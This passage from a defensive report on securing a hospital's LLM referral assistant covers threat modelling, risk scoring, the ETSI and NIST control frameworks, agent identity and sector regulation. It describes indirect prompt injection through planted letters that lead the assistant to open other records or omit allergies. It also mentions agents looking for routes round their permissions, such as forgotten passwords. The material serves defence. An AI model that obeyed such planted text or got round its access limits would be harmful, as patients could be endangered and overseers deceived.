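The attack path above starts with a letter, so the attacker doesn't need a login at the hospital. Some teams model only the chat window and would miss this path. Because only staff can type to the assistant, they would conclude that every attacker needs a login.

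Documents retrieved from the organisation's own database can also contain an attacker's text, so their source is not a reason to trust them. Suppose a clerk files the attacker's letter in a patient's record. Weeks later a genuine letter about that patient arrives from a known practice, the assistant looks up the record, and the planted text enters the model's input. Checking the sender of the new letter would not reveal the attack.

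Other teams list threats without connecting them, a weakness that Nagaraja and Bahsi see in much early-stage threat modelling. An entry such as "prompt injection: high" doesn't show the hospital why it should start with the lookup tool. A diagram also goes out of date when the system changes. If the hospital later lets the assistant book appointments directly, the old diagram will be missing a path that ends in a booking no doctor has checked.

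### Scoring the paths

A real system has many attack paths, and the hospital cannot fix them all at once. Nagaraja and Bahsi propose a way to compare them. They consider three attacker goals for their healthcare assistant: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to records. They draw an *attack-defence tree* for each goal, with the goal at the root, the ways to reach it as branches, and defences attached to the steps they make harder.

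They score the steps with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. One part of it, exploitability, measures how easy an attack is:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The four factors represent how remotely the attacker can work, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to act. Harder attacks have smaller factors. For each step, the researchers use the values of a similar flaw from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

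Where an attacker can choose between several steps, the easiest one sets the score. Where the attacker needs all of them, the hardest one does. A whole path consists of preconditions followed by execution, so its exploitability is

$$E_{\text{path}} = \min\big(E(P),\, E(V^*)\big)$$

where $E(P)$ is the score for the easiest precondition and $E(V^*)$ is the score for carrying out the attack once that precondition holds.

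In the prompt injection path, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model. The tree lists five ways to do this: a stolen login, an infected computer, a malicious user, a stolen access key, or interception of the traffic. The infected computer is the easiest, with a score of 3.89, the highest the formula allows. Execution also scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the harm and rounding up gives a total of 7.5.

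The researchers then recalculated the score for different sets of defences. They did the same for attacks on the orchestrator, the software that runs the tools and passes data between them. The cost scale runs from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), and a range means the controls in the set differ in cost.

| Defences added | Prompt injection score | Cost | Orchestration score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
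| None | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Main preconditions only | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Execution only | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Preconditions and execution | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

Securing only the infected computer helps little, because the attacker can use a stolen login instead. Once all the preconditions are hard to meet, adding human approval for high-impact actions does not lower the prompt injection score further. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage of the method because it can keep an organisation from paying twice for the same reduction.

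The hospital would be wrong to copy that result, because the study's scoring assumes that indirect injection requires the same five preconditions, and somebody who posts a letter needs none of them. Without the precondition stage, the score depends only on execution, and the study's figures give 5.9 with guardrails on the input and 5.3 with human approval as well. The doctor's check therefore does lower the hospital's score, while stronger logins do nothing against this attacker.

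Much of the arithmetic depends on expert judgement. The researchers chose the comparable flaws, decided how far each control would change the factors, and set the cost levels without attacking a system. They assume, for example, that normalising the text, delimiting it and filtering out override commands make prompt injection a high-complexity attack, which cuts the execution score from 3.89 to 2.22. That assumption seems optimistic, because Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text outweighs its label.

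One of the scoring rules is also doubtful. The method treats execution as complex if most of the preconditions are complex, although an attacker needs only one precondition and would pick an easy one. It also counts a tie as complex, which lowers the risk score, though Nagaraja and Bahsi call this choice conservative.

The scores barely distinguish one path from another, since 13 of the 15 branches across the three goals score exactly 7.5. The researchers acknowledge the clustering and recommend looking at how a score changes when defences are added. This is reasonable, as long as the team checks that the tree matches its own system.

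### Turning the assessment into rules

If so much depends on judgement, two assessors may reach different results for the same system. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to prevent this by turning the assessment into a program. An assessor inspects evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The program then works out how strong each ATLAS mitigation is:

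$$\mu = \min(\text{weakest mandatory control},\ \text{strongest alternative control})$$

It uses these strengths to give every ATLAS technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3. A technique gets the top level whenever one of its core mitigations scores 0. The researchers used an automated solver to check the rules for faults, such as a case where strengthening a control made an attack look easier. It found none in 302 checks.

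The same scores will therefore always produce the same result, but people still assign the scores. When two assessors separately scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects, they gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.41. On one of the projects, KServe, which is software for running models, they agreed on only 7 of 15 scores.

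Huang and colleagues note that all but one of the disagreements were by a single level, and they think such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. There is some reason to doubt this, because in 7 of the 12 disagreements one assessor marked a control as absent while the other gave it some credit, and marking a control as absent can push a technique to the top level.

The scores also depend on which version of the rules is used. Under the main version, the five projects in the study scored between 198 and 324 in total, where higher is worse. Under a stricter version that treated every control as mandatory, all five scored 324, the maximum, even after the researchers had raised up to eight controls in each project to full strength. The study tested only 15 of the framework's 62 controls, because public code repositories contain no evidence for most of the others.

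The framework considers three kinds of attacker: someone who tampers with the supply chain, someone who sends requests to the system's interface, and an insider with access to data. The outsider who writes to the hospital does not quite fit any of these, so the hospital itself would have to add that attacker to the rules. The framework would still give the hospital a record that links every result to a score and a piece of evidence. If two staff members scored the controls separately, the record would show where they disagreed.

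## Choosing the controls

The hospital has already derived two controls from its threat model, the restricted lookup tool and the fixed address list, but both came from tracing a single attack path. A standard also includes requirements that tracing attack paths would not reveal, such as who must warn whom about a weakness in the model, and gives outsiders a basis for checking the hospital's work. The hospital takes its requirements from EN 304 223.

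### The phases, principles and roles of EN 304 223

ETSI sorts the standard's 13 principles into five phases of a system's life and, for all but one principle, names the parties it mainly concerns.

| Phase | Principle | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | Operators, developers, data custodians |
| | 2. Design for security as well as function | Operators, developers |
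| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
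| | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Not stated, but most duties fall on operators |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, operators |
| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

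Besides developers and system operators, ETSI defines a third role, the data custodian, who controls the permissions and integrity of the data a system uses. One organisation can have several roles, and the hospital has all three. It operates the assistant, it counts as a developer because it built the system around the rented model, and it counts as a data custodian because it decides who may see patient records. A team that thought of the hospital only as an operator would skip principle 8, and nobody would document the system prompt, because the supplier didn't write it.

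Several duties pass from one role to the next. For example, a developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. If the supplier knows that its model sometimes follows planted instructions, the hospital's doctors are supposed to be told. An operator must also carry out due diligence on an outside provider, but it only "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard, so the hospital could conform to the standard even if its supplier does not.

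Principle 4 also requires an organisation that counts human oversight as a risk control to build technical measures that make the oversight work. For the doctor's check, an "approve" button under the draft would hardly be enough. The hospital could show the letter beside the draft and list every record the assistant opened, which would make a stranger's record easy to notice.

### Five provisions for a connected system

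Provision 5.1.2-6, on permissions, applies wherever an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, inside or outside the organisation. It limits permissions to those the system needs to function, so its strictness depends on how narrowly the organisation describes that function. Almost any access looks necessary if the hospital writes that the assistant "supports referrals", but an assistant described as drafting a reply to one letter needs to read only one record and has no reason to change any. A related provision calls for developers to manage the risk from functions the system doesn't use, such as a model's ability to read images when the application sends it only text.

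Developers, operators and data custodians must keep an inventory of their assets, including how these depend on and connect to each other. For the assistant, that means the model version, the system prompt, the text-extraction software, the lookup tool, the records database, the mail connection, any memory, and the keys that link them. When someone reports a flaw in the extraction software, the hospital can see at once that every letter passes through it. ETSI adds that operators should be able to restore a known good state. If the assistant has a memory, they need clean earlier copies of it, since a planted instruction may have been there for weeks.

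The provision on *cryptographic hashes* deals with tampered models. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint. Developers must publish hashes for the model components they make available to others, so that recipients can recalculate the hash and compare the two. A match shows that the file is the one the developer published, but the check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when it was published. The hospital can't use this check on its rented model because it never receives a file.

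The hospital should treat a log of prompt changes as required. One provision says only that developers "should" keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works. But an earlier provision, 5.1.2-3, says developers "shall" create an audit trail that covers the lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts, which would be hard to do without recording when a prompt changed. Each log entry could hold the old text, the new text, the date, the author and the reason. After an incident, investigators will want to know which instructions the assistant had when the hostile letter arrived.

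Records of data sources serve a similar purpose. Developers who train on public data must document where it came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it, and should at least note the web address and the time of collection. ETSI reasons that people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. The time matters because a harmless page may be poisoned later. This duty falls on the hospital's supplier, but the hospital can do something similar in its own retrieval step by noting which letter or form each passage in a patient's record came from. If a planted instruction turns up later, staff can trace it to its source and find whatever else arrived the same way.

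The introduction to ETSI's standard lists indirect prompt injection among the reasons for writing it, but none of the provisions mentions it. The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as its examples, and all three concern training data. Model inversion infers sensitive information about that data from a model's outputs, and membership inference works out whether a given record was in it. The standard's general duty to withstand adversarial attacks does cover hostile letters, because ETSI defines such an attack as manipulating a model with specially crafted inputs, but a team that worked only through the examples would miss indirect prompt injection, the hospital's main threat.

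### How NIST makes an overlay

Most provisions of EN 304 223 are a sentence or two long. The overlays for SP 800-53 are meant to be more detailed. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, people writing an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for particular risks, fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank, and add guidance for implementers.

The annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued in January, shows how to choose controls. NIST starts with the attacks in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy and matches them to catalogue controls. It then uses the catalogue's "moderate baseline", the standard set for systems where a breach would do moderate harm, to identify the controls it can assume an organisation already has. Finally, it tailors the selected controls to the use case. An organisation without an ordinary security programme cannot start with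 the overlay, which is designed for organisations that already have one.

For example, the outline includes AC-06, the control on least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access its work requires. AC-06 is already in the moderate baseline. NIST leaves the requirement unchanged and adds guidance on what it means for a predictive system. The hospital has no overlay to use for LLM assistants, but it can follow the same steps itself.

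| Part of the AC-06 entry | NIST's outline for predictive AI | A version the hospital could write |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Continuously | Continuously, with a review whenever the assistant gets a new tool |
| Whose access to limit | Users, services, models and pipelines | Staff, the assistant, the lookup tool and the mail connection |
| Identities | Organisations consider unique, non-shared ones | The assistant has an account that nothing else uses |
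| Access allowed | Service accounts reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources | The assistant can read the record of the patient the letter concerns |
| Attacks addressed | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013 | Adds NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection |

The hospital's version is stricter and more specific. NIST's guidance says that organisations "consider" assigning separate identities, which an assessor could hardly enforce.

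That is typical of the outline so far, which covers 11 sample controls, six of them from outside the moderate baseline. All 11 have new guidance, but none has a changed requirement, and only RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, has a value filled in. The catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to scan, and NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. More entries like RA-05 in the overlay would leave operators with fewer points to disagree about.

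The hospital should be careful about applying guidance for one kind of AI to another. For control SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, the outline suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as existing tools identify SQL injection. This may work for a system that scores sensor readings, where a command looks nothing like the data. But a referral letter and an instruction to the model both consist of ordinary sentences, so David C's warning about the comparison with SQL applies here.

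The January outline lists two planned volumes, NISTIR 8605B and 8605D, for generative AI and agents, two of the listed use cases, but NIST has not published a draft of either. NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft, for a single use case, early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST moved the first drafts to the quarter ending in June 2026, and slides NIST (2026) presented in May gave a timeline of 2026 to early 2027 for the series.

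### Giving the assistant its own identity

The hospital's version of AC-06 gives the assistant its own account. Many organisations instead let a new agent use an existing account, which is easier.

A *service account* is a login for a program. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry connects a purchasing assistant through an old service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that nobody had the authority to place. The assistant has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the change automatically. The account had every permission the assistant needed to do this, and no named person was responsible for the assistant. If other programs use the same account, auditors cannot tell from the logs which program acted.

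Letting the agent use a person's login causes a different problem. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent export a customer list. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) points out that the logs will show a legitimate employee running a legitimate export. Investigators would start by questioning the employee, who did not run it.

Darinor describes delegation as the remedy. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing tokens, which programs present to get access. Since January 2020, an OAuth extension called RFC 8693 has let a token identify both the person who delegated a task and the program acting for them. A log can then record that the assistant opened a file on a clerk's authority. Darinor adds that nobody yet enforces the chain of delegation when one agent delegates to another.

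Delegation can also shrink the agent's rights. At the hospital, a clerk could match each incoming letter to a patient, and ordinary software could then issue the assistant a token for that one task. Its rights $R$ would be what all three of the following allow:

$$R = R_{\text{clerk}} \cap R_{\text{assistant}} \cap R_{\text{task}}$$

The clerk may be allowed to open thousands of records and change some of them. The assistant's account is read-only, and the task covers one patient, so the token allows the assistant to read one record. The lookup tool checks the token and ignores any argument for more access in the model's output.

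Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen token. A token stolen at a random point in its life will work, on average, for half of that life, so a thief gets about six months from a key that lasts a year and about five minutes from a token that lasts ten. Short lifetimes do little against prompt injection, because the assistant carries out the planted instruction while its token is still valid.

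NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from 27 August 2026, treats most of this as old advice that people building agents have forgotten. It criticises

- sharing credentials with agents
- keys that never expire, often left unprotected in configuration files and logs
- access far broader than the task
- agents that run on a user's own computer under the user's own account
- too much reliance on human approval.

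NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Most of what it recommends is available now. For example, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes the sender of a token prove that it also holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for permission to take one specific action instead of a whole category of actions. In September, NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting tokens.

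The warning about approvals matters most to the hospital. People who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to an attack on logins in which the attacker sends confirmation requests until the victim accepts one. A doctor who approves eighty drafts in an afternoon is in much the same position, though no attacker is sending the requests. As a partial solution, NIST mentions having people approve a plan of actions in advance. The hospital could similarly let routine lookups run without asking, so that the doctor can concentrate on reviewing the draft.

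NIST also cautions that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still look for a way round them, such as using a forgotten password in a file. Limiting the assistant's own account is therefore not enough if the assistant can access other credentials.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities for agents, bound to facts that a machine can verify, such as a digital signature of the agent's current code and model, with a check at every critical operation. If somebody alters the agent, the check fails and the organisation can cut it off. The hospital could do this for its own code, but for the rented model it can only record the version that the supplier reports.

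Parts of the problem are still unsolved. In NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed the August post with a second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), and plans a practice guide with worked implementations. For now, NIST has set aside agents from untrusted outside sources. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents came up repeatedly at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, and occupied several of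 its groups.

Deciding what least privilege requires is easier for the hospital than for most organizations, because its assistant does the same job every time. It is much harder for an office assistant that might be asked for anything. Even at the hospital, identity controls leave open two gaps described earlier. A letter that names its victim still gets the assistant to open that person's record, and a letter that makes the assistant leave out an allergy needs no extra permission.

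### What a crosswalk reveals

The hospital now has requirements from ETSI, an entry modelled on NIST's overlays, and advice on identity from several sources. A *crosswalk* is a table that shows where such documents deal with the same risk. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and frameworks from NIST and ISO.

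Matching 51 vulnerabilities to 25 frameworks means checking 1,275 pairs, far more than a hospital's security team could work out for itself. With a crosswalk, a team can start from a vulnerability and see which frameworks offer a control for it. It can also start from a framework it already follows and look for vulnerabilities the framework has no control for, much as Zhou and colleagues did on a smaller scale. A crosswalk also saves work when several customers or regulators ask the same question in different words.

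A mapping records that a control and a vulnerability concern the same subject. Suppose the hospital maps prompt injection to ETSI's provision on checking and sanitising inputs, and installs a filter that removes invisible text. The mapping is correct and the control is in place, but instructions in plain sentences still get through. Only an attack on the system would have shown this.

Mappings can also make a system look better defended than it is. If five frameworks each have a control on input checking, the hospital can mark all five as satisfied by the same filter. Its spreadsheet then has five entries for prompt injection, even though an attacker only has to get past that filter.

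Mappings also go out of date. OWASP published a new edition of its LLM list in August 2026, and the attack numbers in NIST's January outline come from the 2025 taxonomy, for which NIST now has a draft successor. The hospital should record which editions each mapping it relies on uses, and keep a separate column for the date and result of each control's last test.

### What an adequate framework must contain

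A control list is only part of a framework. Anyone deciding whether the assistant is secure enough to use needs at least seven things from the framework document. EN 304 223 and the NIST outline each supply some of them.

| Minimum content | What it has to settle | EN 304 223 | NIST's January 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and roles | Which systems it covers and who does what | Yes | Scope for predictive AI, with few separate roles |
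| Threat model | Which attackers and attacks to consider | Requires one, but never names prompt injection in a provision | Links each sample control to numbered attacks |
| Controls | What to put in place | Yes, in general terms | In more detail, for predictive AI only |
| Evidence required | What shows that a control exists and works | Partly, through audit trails and documentation | Mostly left to the organisation |
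| Thresholds | Which result counts as a failure | No | No, the organisation sets its own |
| Change triggers | Which changes reopen the assessment | Yes | For some controls, such as scanning |
| Incident duties | Who contains, reports and repairs, and by when | Partly, with no deadlines | Assumes an existing programme |

The most serious gap in both documents is the lack of thresholds. ETSI tells operators to choose controls in line with cost and their tolerance for risk. NIST's entry on quality metrics says that organisations are not expected to deploy a model that fails the metrics they have defined. In both cases, an organisation can set a lenient threshold and pass it. No committee could set one threshold for both a hospital and a shop, because they can tolerate different failures. But a framework could still require every operator to record its threshold, and the reasons for it, before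 testing, so that the operator could not look at a bad result and decide that it had always been acceptable.

ETSI sensibly requires operators and developers to review threats and risks when they introduce or update a setting, at any stage of the system's life. If the hospital gave the assistant a booking tool, it would have to revisit its threat model. This requirement fails when someone else makes the change. ETSI also requires operators to tell end-users before they update a model, but the hospital cannot warn its doctors about an update that the supplier never mentioned.

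ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan. They should also help those affected by an incident, and should agree the process in their contracts. These provisions don't specify whether the hospital or its supplier must act first when a planted instruction gets through. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. Until then, the hospital will have to settle these responsibilities with its supplier in the contract.

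### Prescribed measures or required outcomes

ETSI's EN 304 223 mixes *prescriptive* and *outcome-based* rules. Prescriptive rules specify the measure to take. For example, developers must publish hashes. Outcome-based rules specify a result, such as systems withstanding adversarial attacks, and leave the method open. Standards writers disagree about how much of each to use.

The best argument for prescribing specific controls is that people can check them. Two assessors will nearly always agree on whether an assistant shares its account with another program. They find it much harder to agree when they have to judge quality, as the study by Huang and colleagues showed. Prescription also suits an organisation without specialists, which can follow an instruction to use expiring tokens more easily than it can prove that its system resists attack. Some measures also work only if everyone does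 them in the same way. For example, a hash is of little use to a recipient who doesn't know how the developer calculated it.

One argument for requiring outcomes rather than specific measures is that measures quickly become outdated. A few years ago, a committee might reasonably have required role labels around all untrusted text. Ye and colleagues have since shown how weak such labels are, but companies would still be adding them to satisfy the rule, and some would have done nothing more. An outcome-based rule would have let them switch to something better, such as a separate program that decides which tool calls to allow. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. A fixed list of measures fits poorly with that approach.

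A requirement to "withstand adversarial attacks" means little unless it specifies an attacker, a test and a pass threshold. No system withstands every attack, so an assessor would have to either take the words literally and fail every system or invent a threshold.

A standard should prescribe specific controls where ordinary code can enforce them, as with accounts, tokens, permissions and logs. These controls are well understood, and they work whatever text reaches the model. The model's own behaviour is less predictable and the defences change every few months, so where a control depends on that behaviour, the standard should require a result and make the operator state how it will measure it.

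The hospital can write its own rules in the same way, requiring that the assistant has a separate account, that its tokens expire after ten minutes, and that each token opens only one record. No permission can stop a hostile letter from making the assistant omit an allergy or other clinical fact from a draft. For that attack, the hospital needs to specify an outcome instead, by limiting how often such drafts may reach the doctor. It still has to choose that limit and find a way to measure it.

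## Adjusting the requirements to a sector

EN 304 223 sets the same 13 principles for hospitals, banks and power stations. All three might rent the same model, and one planted instruction might work against all of them, but the damage would differ, and so might the right response. A bank that suspects an attack on its assistant can hold outgoing payments for an hour, whereas a power station that shuts down for an hour may cut off a city's electricity.

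To adapt the common controls, an organisation needs to know the worst harm an attacker could credibly cause, which security rules it must already follow, and what guidance its sector has on AI. It can then look for the controls and tests that a general framework would not include.

### Health

The worst credible harm at the hospital is that a patient dies after a planted instruction keeps an allergy, or the urgency of the case, out of a draft letter. A leak of thousands of records would affect more people, but the hospital would probably discover it eventually, whereas people might never connect one late appointment with the wording of a letter.

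Patient-data law applies to the assistant in every case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection, requires security that matches the risk, and allows an organisation to process only the data its purpose needs. A lookup tool that can open every record is hard to reconcile with that limit, which is binding, unlike the similar permissions rule in ETSI's standard. In the United States, the Security Rule under the health-privacy law HIPAA requires a risk analysis, access controls and audit logs. Both laws also require a contract with any supplier that handles patient data for the hospital. The model's supplier receives every letter and record in the model's input, so the hospital needs such a contract with it before the assistant receives its first letter. Larger hospitals in the EU also fall under NIS2, a directive that makes organisations in essential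 sectors manage their cyber risk, including the risk from suppliers.

Device law applies only if the assistant is a medical device, which depends on what its maker intends it to do. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. That probably includes suggesting a drug or ranking patients by urgency, but not drafting a reply about an appointment. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess devices in those classes, and needing that assessment would make the assistant a high-risk system under the AI Act. A hospital that makes a device only for its own patients can skip most of the procedure, but it must still meet the regulation's safety requirements and explain why no product on the market would meet those patients' needs.

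US law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to the patient
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The last condition is the hardest for an LLM to meet. The reasons it gives for a recommendation are also generated text, and they may not be what produced the recommendation. An assistant that only drafts, and shows the letter beside the draft, is more likely to meet the condition.

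Since March 2023, the United States has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, show that they can supply patches, and list the software components. The list can name a rented model, but it won't show that the supplier has since retrained it. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 adds threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning. The guidance is for device makers, so a hospital may never read it if its assistant doesn't meet the definition of a medical device. An assistant that only drafts text can still harm a patient by leaving something out.

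Someone applying a general framework would also miss that omission. ETSI's provisions on input checking and human oversight apply equally to all the text in a draft. Only clinicians can decide which facts from the letter and the record must appear in the reply, and a security tester needs their list of those facts to recognise a successful attack.

### Finance

A bank's worst case is money leaving many accounts faster than anyone can stop it. The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, has warned that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. If many of them use the same model, an attack on its supplier could also affect them all at once.

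The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 and binds banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It covers digital services that a firm buys on a continuing basis, which would normally include a rented LLM. The firm remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, even for work it outsources. It must keep a register of its technology contracts. Before it signs one for a critical or important function, it must consider whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier. Contracts must state where the supplier processes data, how it helps in an incident, and when the firm may end the contract. For critical or important functions, the firm also needs rights to inspect the supplier, a workable exit plan, and notice of developments that could materially affect the service.

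The duty to give notice comes close to the protection that Zhou and colleagues found missing for customers of rented models, but DORA ties the notice to the supplier's ability to deliver the agreed service levels. If those levels cover only speed and uptime, a supplier could switch to a cheaper model and still meet them. A bank should therefore write the model's name and version into the agreed service.

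DORA also lets European supervisors oversee critical suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No specialist LLM developer was on it, though the cloud companies also sell access to LLMs.

US guidance is less strict. On 19 February 2026 the Treasury released an AI lexicon and a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, both non-binding according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). The Treasury's framework turns NIST's general framework into instructions for financial firms. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, it includes a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI and a matrix of 230 control objectives sorted by stage of adoption, so that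 a firm can match its effort to its use of AI. The Treasury had planned six resources for February (Mcarthur, 2026, *US Announces Cybersecurity, AI Risk Management Initiative*), and four were still to come after these two.

The framework's co-authors include the Cyber Risk Institute, which American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes as a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations. The controls are therefore probably workable, though an industry group is unlikely to have agreed to anything its members strongly oppose. ZwillGen expects the framework to be used in examinations and contract negotiations even where no regulator adopts it. Binding duties come from older rules. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* reports that the brokerage regulator FINRA confirmed in its 2026 report that its rules and the securities laws still apply when firms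 use generative AI.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and every kind of AI, but none is in effect yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the start date for oversight and risk-management systems, and 7 October 2028 for controls over an AI system's life cycle and the capabilities a firm needs to run them. The guidelines are not law, but they set out what MAS expects of the firms it supervises. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are responsible for the AI in the services they deliver, even when another party developed or runs it. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial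 sector* (2025) noted that the consultation draft also named prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks.

Guidance on agents is still incomplete, and MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what more it needs (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). In the meantime, firms can use a toolkit that MAS and 24 companies published in March, which covers agents as well as older kinds of AI (Mondo Visione, 2026, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*).

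In finance, a general framework would miss the agents that belong to someone else. The hospital issues tokens to its own assistant, but a bank's customers may use agents run by companies the bank has never dealt with. MAS is developing a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank check such an agent's identity, authority and mandate, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. MAS's chief, Chia Der Jiun, has told customers not to give agents their login details until safeguards improve, as reported by Goh (2026), in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*.

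A mandate might allow an agent to pay one electricity company up to a fixed sum each month. The bank's ordinary software could then refuse anything else, whatever text the agent had read. The software would still allow payment of a forged bill in that company's name if the amount was below the limit.

### Industrial control and energy

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controllers that open valves in a water plant. Engineers who run it usually rank safety first, availability second, and confidentiality well below both, because a valve that opens at the wrong moment can kill people, while a leaked pressure reading rarely hurts anyone by itself.

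This order changes which controls are suitable. The standard response to a compromised office computer is to disconnect it, but disconnecting a controller in a plant may be the most dangerous response unless the process first reaches a safe state. A two-second delay from a filter is harmless for an email but could make a control command useless. Confidentiality still matters, because network plans and logic diagrams stay useful for years and help an attacker prepare a precise attack.

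Power companies already have binding security rules. In North America, the critical infrastructure protection standards of the reliability organisation NERC are mandatory for the high-voltage grid, and in the EU the energy sector falls under NIS2. Neither was written with LLMs in mind. The guidance that does address them is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. It notes that international AI standards mostly fit office IT, yet it refers plant operators to the ETSI specification that later became EN 304 223, presumably because nothing closer exists.

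CISA's firmest advice is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can be unreliable and can invent plausible data. To show where AI fits, CISA uses the Purdue Model, which sorts industrial equipment into levels from 0 (sensors and motors) to 5 (the company's business network). Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while LLMs typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they can analyse data exported from the plant.

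A general framework would miss the need to control the direction of data flow. A rule of least privilege would still permit a narrow two-way connection between the assistant and the plant. CISA prefers that the plant push data out, through one-way transfer where possible, and that the AI have no standing connection back in. With this setup, if an attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance report, the assistant may write bad advice but cannot send a command to a turbine. The attack then works only if an engineer follows the advice, so CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and what they see and hear themselves.

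Operators also need a way to run the process without the AI. CISA calls for failsafes that return control to conventional automation or to people, and warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to take over. It also advises operators buying equipment to ask whether the product can work without a constant link to the vendor's cloud, and to agree on when they may switch off the AI features.

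False alarms need more attention than they would get in an office. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false positives with how often real faults occur. If $b$ is the share of checks in which a fault is really present, $d$ the share of faults the system detects and $f$ the share of healthy machines it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If 1% of checks involve a fault, and the system detects 90% of faults but also raises an alarm on 5% of fault-free checks, only about 15% of its alarms are real. Engineers will soon learn to ignore the system. An attacker who can trigger extra alarms can make that happen sooner, or cause a shutdown directly.

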